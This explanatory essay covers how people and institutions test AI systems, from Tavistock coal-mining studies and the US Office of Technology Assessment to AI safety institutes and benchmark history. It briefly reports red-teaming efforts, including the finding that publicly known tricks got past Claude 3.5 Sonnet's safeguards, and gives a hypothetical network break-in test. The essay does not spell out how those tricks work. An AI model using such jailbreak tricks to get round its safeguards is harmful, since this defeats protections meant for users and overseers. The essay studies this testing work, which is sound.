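# The Sociotechnical Study of AI Evaluation and Safety Testing

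## AI testing as a system of people, institutions and tools

The sociotechnical study of AI evaluation is research into how people and organisations test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and how their working arrangements affect the results. Developers use tests to decide whether to release a model, governments to decide which rules apply to it, and customers to decide whether to buy it. People choose what each test looks for, write the tasks, pay for the computing power and summarise the results. Researchers from computer science, sociology and science and technology studies (the study of how scientific and technical work gets done) examine those choices, much as a sociologist of medicine might examine how a hospital reaches its diagnoses.

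### Basic terms

An *evaluation* is a planned procedure that produces evidence about what an AI system can do, tends to do or causes, to inform a decision. A hospital that tries out a note-taking program on fifty recorded consultations before signing a contract is running an evaluation. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a survey of more than 125 papers, include the same purpose in their definition and warn that people often use the word to mean different things. A developer or regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" usually wants to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while a company considering adopting it wants to know whether it can take over a particular job. Even within the European Union's AI Act, "evaluation" refers to measuring capabilities in one article and finding risks in another.

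*Safety testing* is evaluation that checks whether a system can cause harm, does cause harm, or resists people who try to use it for harm. One example is checking whether a chatbot will give working instructions for making a poison.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. MMLU, for example, is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Every system faces the same questions, so a difference in score should reflect a difference between the systems. *Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The name comes from US military war games during the Cold War, in which some American soldiers played the Soviet enemy. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tried to make large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) produce harmful content (Gillespie,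 Shaw and colleagues, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, 2024).

According to Burden and colleagues, benchmark results are typically averages, while safety tests often report the worst case. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, a benchmark would report a 99% refusal rate, while a red team would report the one request it answered.

*First-party evaluation* is done by the system's developer, and *third-party evaluation* is done by an outside body. OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-4 model before the release in March 2023 were first-party. HELM, a suite of tests that a Stanford University research centre runs on many companies' models, is third-party. The boundary can blur. Gillespie and colleagues note that OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety work, to help test GPT-4. These outsiders did some of the testing, but OpenAI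 decided what to ask of them. A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model and their results, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-4.

### What "sociotechnical system" means

A *sociotechnical system* is an arrangement of people, organisations, rules and tools whose results depend on how these parts work together. The term goes back to studies of British coal mining that the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, began in 1949. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) gives a first-hand account. Productivity in the mines was not rising in step with mechanisation. Men were leaving for factory work, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

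Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the Institute, published their analysis in 1951. In the older "hand-got" method, small teams worked closely together and did every task themselves. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode on the article, describes how the mechanised "longwall" method then spread the men out along a much longer coal face and across several shifts. Each man now had a single task, and supervisors took over coordination.

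The decisive observation came from a South Yorkshire pit where Bamforth had once worked. Men on its Haighmoor seam used mechanised methods but had organised themselves into groups that swapped roles and shifts with little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. Trist concluded that the machinery allowed more than one way of organising the work. Output and job satisfaction depended on how well the people and the equipment fitted together, so an engineer who considered only the equipment, or a manager who considered only morale, would miss the cause of a failure.

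A later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, measured the difference by comparing two coal faces in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay arrangement. On the other, 41 men worked as a single group, rotated jobs and shared their pay equally.

About a quarter of all time on the divided face went on extra work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen, for example, were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. Absence was 20.0 percent on the divided face and 8.2 percent on the shared one. Output was 67 percent of the estimated potential on the divided face and 95 percent on the shared one, not adjusted for the divided face's poorer haulage. The researchers had picked two extreme cases, with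 different men and slightly different coal, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of organisation. They do show how much results can differ with the same cutting machinery.

Applied to AI testing, the claim would be that the same model and test software can yield different findings under different contracts, deadlines and divisions of labour. Trist thought such studies should be done at three levels: the work group, the whole organisation and society. For AI, these would be the team that runs a test, the company or institute that employs it, and the wider field of developers, regulators and funders. Trist also reports that his colleague Fred Emery proposed in 1959 to reserve the term "sociotechnical" for organisations that depend directly on material means for their output. A testing team meets this narrower definition because it can produce nothing without computing power and access to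 a model.

The word has since spread beyond that use, and several researchers complain that it has lost its meaning. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf (2024) object that policy documents leave it undefined or use it to mean only that technology and society interact. They add that some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's responsibility. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, call the term "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". One pattern they describe is instrumental use, in which a company adopts the vocabulary to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant and changes little else.

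Their preliminary findings come from an ongoing review whose search returned 1,525 articles. They do not report how many articles fit each pattern, so the complaint is an informed judgement, not a measured rate. Both texts also repeat a version of the origin story in which mine owners hired the Tavistock researchers. In Trist's account, however, the industry was already publicly owned, government research funds paid for the work, and the team was not welcome at the coal face under the National Coal Board's auspices. It got in because Bamforth knew the pit, and local managers and the union agreed.

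Writers who call AI testing "sociotechnical" can avoid the complaint only by naming the people, institutions and tools involved and explaining how the result would change if one of them changed.

### Evaluating AI in society, and studying the evaluators

Two research projects now share the label "sociotechnical". One evaluates an AI system in its social setting. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from the AI developer Google DeepMind, is the best-known statement of this approach. It starts from system safety engineering, which developed because checking each component separately does not work well where software and people interact freely. A model that passes every isolated test may still do harm once people use it, and a worrying ability may do no harm in a setting that limits its effects.

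They therefore propose evaluation at three layers, each of which adds context:

- *Capability*: what the system and its technical parts do in isolation, including the data used to train the model.
- *Human interaction*: what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes.
- *Systemic impact*: the effects on institutions and on society as a whole.

They use misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is reading, what they are using the system for and whether the application labels synthetic content clearly. Whether public trust in shared media then suffers depends on other factors, such as whether there are institutions that provide authoritative information or check facts. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once.

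Other researchers have pursued the same project with different methods. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), compares the spread of a model's answers with the answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. In *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, Schwartz recommends field tests in which people work through realistic scenarios, for example to find out when users rely too much on a system. She also concedes that practitioners are often unsure how to apply a sociotechnical approach.

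The other project, and the subject here, studies the evaluators. In the misinformation example, a researcher would ask who wrote the test items, whose fact-checks counted as the truth, who paid for the work and why the team stopped when it did. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI evaluators want red teaming to be effective and replicable, while sociologists also see it as labour that specific people do in specific institutions. The four writers work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that develops AI. They present the essay as a set of observations and a call for research, without new data.

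The two projects look for social factors in different places. Chen and Metcalf concentrate on deployment, where a system meets people outside the laboratory, because that is where policy takes effect. In a footnote, they grant that scholars of science and technology would rightly insist that a technical system inside the laboratory is sociotechnical too. The study of evaluators starts from that point. Weidinger and colleagues offer some support for it, writing that evaluation is never neutral because people must decide what to evaluate, how to measure it and what counts as a good result. Adding layers to an evaluation adds more of these decisions.

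### The actors and what each can see

The people who make these decisions have different information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps six types of actor to lay the basis for a computer simulation, which it treats as a source of hypotheses. The table follows this map but calls model providers "developers" and consumers "users".

| Actor | What it can see | What it decides |
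|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own user data, internal red-team results and sales figures; public scores and news about competitors | How to train a model and when to release it |
| Evaluators | The results of the tests they run | Which tests to design, publish and retire |
| Users | Published scores, news coverage and their own experience | Which system to adopt |
| Regulators | Public leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and news coverage | Which evaluations and disclosures to require |
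| Funders | Scores, market adoption, the tone of news coverage and past incidents | Where to put money |
| Media | Scores, market shifts, incidents and regulatory action | What to report |

Only the developer holds the internal record. In Dave and colleagues' account, regulators cannot directly observe a model's capabilities or its users' satisfaction, so they act on public signals. Users are in a similar position. Dave and colleagues compare AI capability to a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after paying for it, such as a car repair. A published score substitutes for that knowledge, and users who never look at a leaderboard may still see the score in a news story.

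Evaluators can test a model directly, but outside bodies depend on others for access and income. Dave and colleagues note that these bodies may face conflicts of interest when they sell services to the companies whose models they test. A developer that tests its own model appears in two rows of the table.

The map's units are institutions, so it also leaves out individual testers. This matters for studying evaluators because testers see things that their institutions may never write down. In red teaming alone, Gillespie and colleagues list internal staff, event volunteers, crowdworkers hired through outside vendors and professional security firms.

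### A hypothetical test, from commission to headline

The following case and all its figures are hypothetical. It follows Weidinger and colleagues' sequence for a directed evaluation: choosing a target, turning it into something observable, measuring it, and judging the result against a standard.

A developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. Its safety policy requires a test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause serious harm if misused. The head of safety policy chooses to focus on the threat that the model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The developer hires an outside security firm and gives it access to the model for three weeks.

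The firm's engineers build 20 simulated company networks, five of them with fully updated software. The project manager allows the model ten attempts at each network, because the contract pays for that much computing time. The test measures the share of networks the model breaks into at least once. Whether break-ins on such networks capture "cyber risk" is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

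The model enters nine of the 20 networks, or 45 percent. It enters none of the five with updated software. It succeeds in 24 of 200 attempts, or 12 percent.

Months earlier, a committee at the developer had decided that a model counts as a high cyber risk if it breaks into at least half the networks. This one breaks into slightly fewer than half. Safety, legal and communications staff agree on a sentence for the system card: "In third-party testing, the model did not reach our threshold for high cyber risk." A journalist with an hour to file writes the headline "New AI model passes hacking test".

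Everyone in this story has acted honestly, and a reasonable person could have decided differently at each point.

| Decision | Who made it | Another reasonable choice | The sentence that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The developer's head of safety policy | Test whether the model helps an untrained person to break in | "Novices with the model entered more networks than novices without it", or the opposite |
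| Tasks | The firm's engineers | Leave out the five updated networks, on the ground that many companies update late | "The model entered 60 percent of test networks and reached our threshold for high cyber risk" |
| Effort | The firm's project manager, within the developer's budget | Allow 50 attempts at each network, after which the model enters two more | "The model entered 55 percent of test networks and reached our threshold for high cyber risk" |
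| Pass mark | A committee at the developer | Set the mark at 40 percent | "The model reached our threshold for high cyber risk" |
| Wording | The developer's safety, legal and communications staff | Report the count | "The model entered nine of 20 simulated company networks without human help" |

The journalist could also have used the count in the last row to write that an AI model had hacked nearly half of its test networks. The record supports both headlines. Readers of either one may also infer how the model will behave on real networks from how it behaved on simulated ones, a step that sociologists of testing call projection.

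Most of the detail is lost before the result reaches the public. The firm knows about the 24 successes in 200 attempts and the five networks the model failed to breach. A regulator who reads the system card knows that the model fell below a threshold but may not know what the threshold was, and a user who reads the headline knows only that the model passed.

Publishing more would fix some of this. With the full record of attempts, an outsider could apply a different pass mark, drop the updated networks or rewrite the sentence. But the record would not show what the model would have done with 50 attempts, against networks the engineers never built, or with a novice using it. Finding that out requires another test, which takes money and access to the developer's model.

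## The history of technology assessment and the rise of AI testing institutes

A regulator who has only a developer's system card to rely on is in much the same position as the US Congress in the early 1960s. Federal agencies were proposing costly space and defence programmes, and the expert witnesses were often the scientists who had designed them and would spend the money. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained about this in 1963 when he introduced a bill to create a congressional science office. The bill never reached the floor, but in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *Technology assessment* is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, meant to inform public decisions.

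AI testing also grew out of the work of engineers who compared machines on fixed tasks to learn how well they performed. The government AI institutes founded since 2023 largely share the purpose of technology assessors, who wanted to know what a technology would do to society, but they took most of their methods from the engineers.

### Congress builds its own assessor

*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) reconstructs the origins of the Office of Technology Assessment from hearings, floor debates and the minutes of its board. The idea came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science. He worried about the side effects of technology, above all on the environment, and wanted a body that would warn Congress of them early.

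Larry Ruff, an economist, opposed the plan. He told the subcommittee that no committee could trace the effects of a technology, even one from the past, and that Congress should make polluters pay instead. Industry critics spoke of "technology arrestment" and suspected that the plan was regulation in disguise. Daddario answered that the office would only supply information. Its supporters increasingly presented it as a counterweight to the president's experts.

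That argument won the bill's passage, but the House first changed who would sit on the office's board. The original design gave the president four appointments to an 11-member board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, judged that three more members would be under presidential influence, and he persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress instead. The House then passed the bill 256 to 118. In Kunkle's reading, Congress got an adviser that answered its questions but gave up the independent early-warning body that Daddario had first imagined.

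### How OTA produced a report

Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on the governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). They appointed the director, approved each major study and authorised its release. An advisory council of outside experts soon lost its influence. The board approved OTA's first study without waiting for the council to meet, and the council's chairman resigned in 1975. OTA's second director drew up his own list of priorities and served barely a year.

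*The Assessment Process* describes how OTA usually carried out a full assessment, which took one to two years. A committee chairman asked for a study, often jointly with the senior member of the other party. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources and whether interest was broad and bipartisan, and the director took a proposal to the board. If the board agreed, staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to criticise plans and drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views from the panel rather than agreement, and kept responsibility for the conclusions itself. After reviews by staff and outside experts, the director and then the board cleared the report, which went first to the requesting committee and last to the public.

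The OTA had a staff of about 200. *Technology Assessment*, an overview in the OTA archive, lists 143 permanent posts and describes the rest of the staff as temporary recruits for particular studies. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops. The OTA's reports set out options and their likely effects but did not recommend a policy.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the 1972 act barred OTA from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. However, federal departments had to give it information on request, and its board could issue subpoenas. The AI institutes started from roughly the opposite position, with engineers who could run tests but no general right to a developer's model or records.

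### Why Congress closed it

OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and they withdrew OTA's funding. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own final record, *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law.

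Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) complained that it was slow and that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, said that its reports too often arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" but argued that they could do the same work in other agencies. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the other agencies employed auditors, budget analysts and researchers who were busy with members' requests, and that none of them could replace a technical staff under a bipartisan board.

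Bias was the most damaging charge against OTA, and the dispute over President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan shows how hard it was to settle. A 1984 OTA study cast doubt on the plan. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused an OTA division of setting out to discredit it, and cited experts from the missile defence office and a national weapons laboratory who disputed the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they commended it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Each side could point to qualified experts and question the other's choice of experts. Kunkle reports that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards, which protected its reputation but made it look more like the agencies it supposedly duplicated.

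The Congressional Research Service collects these views but does not measure how often reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were late, duplicated or biased. It also has a stake in the matter, since members of Congress proposed giving it OTA's work. OTA's one review of itself was also a first-party evaluation. Five of its staff reviewed a sample of 18 reports and asked outside observers for their opinions, under an advisory panel made up mainly of senior OTA staff.

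A plan to move most of the analysts to the Congressional Research Service failed. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began doing part of the work in 2002 and had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster reports would have only partly answered Walker's complaint. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that attempts to control a technology face a problem of timing. While a technology is young enough to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

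The Collingridge dilemma combines an *information problem* with a *power problem*. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is well developed and widely used. By then it is *entrenched*, meaning that firms, customers and infrastructure have adjusted to it and are hard to change.

Writers on AI policy often cite Collingridge's dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. However, Collingridge drew on cases such as nuclear power stations, which take years to build and decades to pay for. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so it is worth checking separately whether each half of the dilemma applies to AI.

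The information problem also arises with AI, but in a different form. A popular chatbot gains users quickly, so evidence about its effects can arrive within weeks, but that evidence also goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years. It gives the example of rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such rules may miss the improvements that developers can now also get by using more computing power when a model answers a question. People learn more about a nuclear reactor design the longer it runs, whereas some of what they learn about an AI model no longer applies to the next release.

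How well people can anticipate a technology's risks depends on the kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some 40 years of environmental and safety regulation. Societies managed risks comparatively well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, because even a new kind of factory emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They struggled when harm depended on how people responded to the technology. By that reasoning, testers can prepare for a model that breaks into computers through known software flaws before it exists, but they will find it much harder to foresee what happens when millions of people confide in a chatbot. The article lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, whose names each cover so many different activities that rules can easily miss their target. Its categories rest on one scholar's reading of selected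 cases, and it concedes that some apparent successes may have been luck.

The answer to the power problem is different for a model than for the industry around it. Collingridge called a decision *corrigible* if people could find and correct a mistake in it, and he called the expense of correcting it the *control cost*. A model that runs only on its developer's servers does well on both measures, because the developer can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

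The industry is much less flexible. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. New model versions have short lead times, but the data centres they run in fit the rest of the description. A small number of models also support a wide range of applications, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so withdrawing one can disrupt many businesses that had no part in building it. Collingridge also thought that competition made correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design and stop looking for alternatives.

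A test before release therefore comes early enough to change one model but late for changing the industry's direction. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. He recommended small, reversible steps and continued monitoring. For AI, that would mean retesting after each substantial update and staying able to reverse it.

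### What later forms of assessment changed

By the time OTA closed, several European parliaments had their own technology assessment offices. These offices differ in how close they are to politicians. In France, members of parliament carry out assessments themselves. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has its own staff, and the Dutch Rathenau Institute works outside parliament. The main client of all these offices, like OTA's, is a legislature seeking advice.

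Other reformers favoured *participatory* assessment, in which ordinary citizens do part of the work. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation, argued that OTA had encouraged a misleading belief that policy analysis can be objective, and so had hidden the value judgements in its choice of questions. Former OTA staff rejected the related charge that they had shut out the public, but their panels consisted mostly of experts and representatives of organised interests.

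The Danish Board of Technology developed the best-known version, the consensus conference, in the late 1980s. About 15 lay people spend two weekends learning about a subject and drafting questions. They then question experts in public over several days and withdraw to write a report with their own conclusions, which Parliament is free to ignore. The citizens decide what to ask and how to interpret the answers, whereas OTA consulted widely but wrote the conclusions itself.

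Constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands, moves assessment into the design process. Johan Schot and Arie Rip, who set out the approach in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997), wanted developers, users and affected groups to influence a technology while engineers were still making choices about it. This addresses the power problem, because a design is easier to change than a finished product. Genus and Stirling object that in practice the approach has mainly involved scientists, firms, funders and policymakers, and has given citizens little role.

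In 2002, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed *real-time* assessment, in which social scientists would work alongside a research programme from the start. They would study comparable technologies from the past, map what researchers were doing, and follow public attitudes. They would feed their findings back while the research continued, instead of relying mainly on a single report at the end.

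*Health technology assessment* developed differently and became part of routine administration. Its practitioners compare a drug, device or procedure with existing care, usually by health gained and money spent. In England, for example, when the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, founded in 1999, recommends a medicine through its appraisal programme, the National Health Service must normally pay for it. No spending decision followed automatically from OTA's reports.

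### From computer speed tests to AI benchmarks

Benchmarking began because computer manufacturers quoted speeds that buyers could not compare. Engineers responded by writing standard programs to run on every machine. In 1976 Harold Curnow of the British government's Central Computer Agency and Brian Wichmann of the National Physical Laboratory published Whetstone, an artificial program that imitated the mix of operations in typical scientific software. Manufacturers learned to tune their products to such programs.

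In 1988 a group of workstation makers founded what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, which built its tests from real applications. The manufacturers who wrote the rules also sold the machines, and tuning to the tests continued. New compilers, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, made one of the first suite's programs run so much faster that its score no longer indicated much about performance on ordinary work, and the organisation dropped the program in 1992.

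In AI research, the push for common tests came from a government funder. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the Bell Laboratories engineer John Pierce, judged that machine translation had failed to match human translators on quality or cost. Funding collapsed, and Pierce later attacked speech recognition, where he thought researchers relied too often on impressive demonstrations.

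The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, resumed funding speech recognition research in the 1980s under a stricter arrangement, now known as the *common task* method. Every team received the same recordings to train its system. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held back a separate set of recordings for testing and scored every system in the same way. The teams then met to compare methods. A programme manager could see from the error rates whether the funding was producing progress, and a team could not choose examples that flattered its system.

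The method spread to text search, translation and image recognition. NIST's collections of handwritten digits became the basis of MNIST, which many students used to train their first image classifiers. University researchers organised the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, and kept the test labels private.

With language models, this division of labour weakened. Anyone can download the MMLU exam questions together with the answers. A developer can run them on its own model, choose the instructions for each question and publish the score. Everyone still shares the same task, but often no referee marks the answers. Third-party projects such as Stanford's HELM restored part of the referee's role by running many models under the same conditions.

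### The AI institutes and their changing names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The United States announced an institute of the same name that week and placed it inside NIST, the agency that had once scored DARPA's speech tests. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024.

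AI testing institutes have a similar task to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), though no law or staff connects them to it. They give a government its own technical judgement so that it need not rely on the people who build the technology. The British institute hired engineers from AI companies and universities to write and run tests, work that the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 would have forbidden at OTA.

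At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the European Union as members, and has since run joint testing exercises.

In 2025 the British and US institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. In February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced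 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

These decisions changed what the institutes said they would look for, which is the first of the choices that shape a test result. But both national bodies had tested for cyber and biological risks before they were renamed, and they kept those subjects afterwards. The British institute also kept studying how chatbots persuade people, a subject well beyond computer security. The names mainly reflect what ministers wanted to emphasise, so finding out how far the work changed would require comparing the tests from before and after.

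### One OTA study and one institute evaluation

OTA's first study, *Drug Bioequivalence* (July 1974), dealt with generic drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted it because drug manufacturers and government experts had given his health subcommittee contradictory testimony. Its counterpart in AI testing is the first joint evaluation by the British and US institutes, which examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

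| | OTA on generic drugs, 1974 | British and US institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can doctors and patients rely on chemically equivalent drugs from different makers to work in the same way? | What can this model do in biology, cyber operations and software development, and can users get round its safeguards? |
| Evidence | An expert panel's review of existing studies, standards and regulation | New tests on the model, with earlier models for comparison |
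| Audience | A Senate subcommittee, then Congress and the public | The developer and two governments, then the public |
| Power to act | None of its own; Congress could legislate | None of its own; the developer gave access voluntarily and decided on release |

The drug panel at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that existing standards did not guarantee equivalent effects. This was a judgement about a whole system of regulation, and it answered a question politicians were already arguing over. The AI testing institutes produced narrower, more direct findings. The US team reported, for example, that in most cases publicly known tricks got past the safeguards it tested. OTA could not have produced such a finding about a drug, because it could not run a laboratory. But the institutes' tests did not address whether society should accept a model with those weaknesses, or who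 should decide.

The two cases also differ in timing. Kennedy's subcommittee received its study while the policy was still undecided. Anthropic released the upgraded model to the public on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November.

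## What a test result stands for

The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet described how the model behaved on tasks the British and US institutes had chosen. Projecting from those tasks to the model's behaviour with its users meant assuming that the tasks were enough like real use. Sociologists have studied this kind of projection since the 1980s in work on missiles, jet engines and physics experiments, where people also rely on test results they cannot easily check against events.

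### Projection and similarity

Trevor Pinch, a sociologist of technology, argued in a 1993 article that drawing a conclusion from a test depends on judging that the test and the real event are similar in the ways that matter. Stark (2020), in *Testing and Being Tested in Pandemic Times*, calls the article the canonical paper on the subject. Engineers put a scale model of an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel and conclude that the full-size wing will perform well in flight. A technician tries a microphone before a concert and concludes that it will work when Mick Jagger is holding it. The test and the real event are never identical, since the model wing is smaller than the real one and Jagger is louder than the technician.

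Pinch distinguished tests by when they take place. A *prospective* test comes before a technology is in use, as when a developer tests a model before release. A *current* test checks something that people are already using. A *retrospective* test comes afterwards, usually when investigators want to know why something failed and have to project from the test bench back to the accident.

One of Pinch's examples was the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters compared the forecast with earlier flights. On the coldest flight, with the seals at about 12°C, hot gas had leaked past them. The engineers expected the seals to be below freezing the next morning and advised against launching. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at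 about 24°C. Both sides had the same flight record but disagreed about whether the difference in temperature mattered. The company's managers overruled their engineers, NASA launched, and all seven crew members died.

Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, clamped a piece of O-ring, dipped it in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back. His retrospective test was very persuasive, but it also needed a similarity judgement, because he had tested a scrap of rubber in a glass rather than a full ring under pressure in a rocket joint.

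### Disputes over missiles and birds

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied a projection from tests to wartime use that nobody could check. The US Air Force measured the accuracy of its nuclear missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific to Kwajalein, in the Marshall Islands. The test missiles differed from the ones in the silos, because technicians had moved them to the test site and replaced the warheads with instruments. The route also differed, since in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, and critics argued that unmeasured variations along the wartime route could push a missile off course. Defenders replied that they understood the gravity field well enough to correct for it. Only a flight along the wartime route could have settled the dispute, and no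 government could fire a test missile at the Soviet Union.

Most people in the field accepted the accuracy figures anyway, and MacKenzie asked why. Marres and Stark (*Put to the Test*, 2020) quote his answer that neither logic nor reality is enough to explain this acceptance. Accredited specialists had agreed on what counted as an adequate test, and that agreement was always open to challenge.

MacKenzie also noticed that confidence varied with a person's position. The people who built guidance systems knew their weak points and had some doubts. Those who depended on the missiles but were further from the work were the most confident. The greatest doubts came from outsiders, including supporters of bombers, which competed with missiles for money. He called this pattern the "certainty trough", a dip in uncertainty among those in the middle. He offered it as a sketch and did not measure it.

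Jet engines are easier to study because the test rules are public and aircraft hit birds every day. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the bird test that a new engine must pass before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it. Engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at maximum climbing power and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a cannon. They also fire separate volleys of eight medium-sized birds and sixteen small ones. The engine fails if it catches fire, cannot be shut down or throws blade fragments through its housing. In the tests with smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its power.

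Critics dispute the similarity at almost every point:

- *Species*: The rules set the weight of the bird but not the species. Engineers often use chickens, which are cheap but rarely fly into engines. When a cormorant badly damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson blamed the bird's unusually dense build.
- *Flocks*: One aircraft left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, far more than the sixteen birds in the largest volley. The tests include no volleys of large birds such as geese.
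- *Speed*: The cannon fires at 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at 250 knots or more at low altitude. The FAA says that the lower speed puts more stress on the critical part of the blade. The Airline Pilots Association calls that an unproven assumption.

The result also depends on judgement after the birds have hit. Downer reports that if two birds strike the same fan blade and the engine fails, the FAA may call the event unrepresentative and allow a retest. It may also order a retest if an engine passes but the birds missed the designated points.

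Real flocks are irregular, so engineers who imitated them closely to make a test more realistic could not repeat it or compare one engine with another. In Stark's summary of an earlier paper by Downer, the FAA gradually gave up some realism for control, because it mainly wanted to know whether a new engine was more or less reliable than its predecessors. That question needs a weaker similarity judgement. Even if chickens are a poor substitute for geese, they may be equally poor for both engines, and the comparison can still be valid. Similarly, an AI benchmark with unrealistic tasks may still rank two models correctly while revealing little about how much harm either could do.

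### The experimenter's regress

In the bird tests, engineers agree on when an engine has caught fire, but with other tests, people sometimes cannot agree on whether the test itself worked. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has followed the search for gravitational waves since 1972, calls this problem the *experimenter's regress*.

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space and time predicted by Einstein's theory. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with a large aluminium bar, which should vibrate when a wave passes. Six other experiments found nothing, but the dispute continued because Weber criticised all six and his own critics found fault with five, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar slides on Collins's work. Physicists could tell whether a detector was good only by checking that it gave the right result, but they needed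 a good detector to find out what the right result was.

Collins asked physicists how they decided whom to believe. They mentioned the experimenters' reputations, the size of their laboratories, their past failures and even their nationality. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), Collins says that defeating Weber's claim took both the negative results and hard work by certain scientists to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

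AI testers face the same circular problem when a model fails at a dangerous task. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too few attempts. To know whether their method brought out everything the model can do, they would need to know what the model can do, which is what they are trying to measure.

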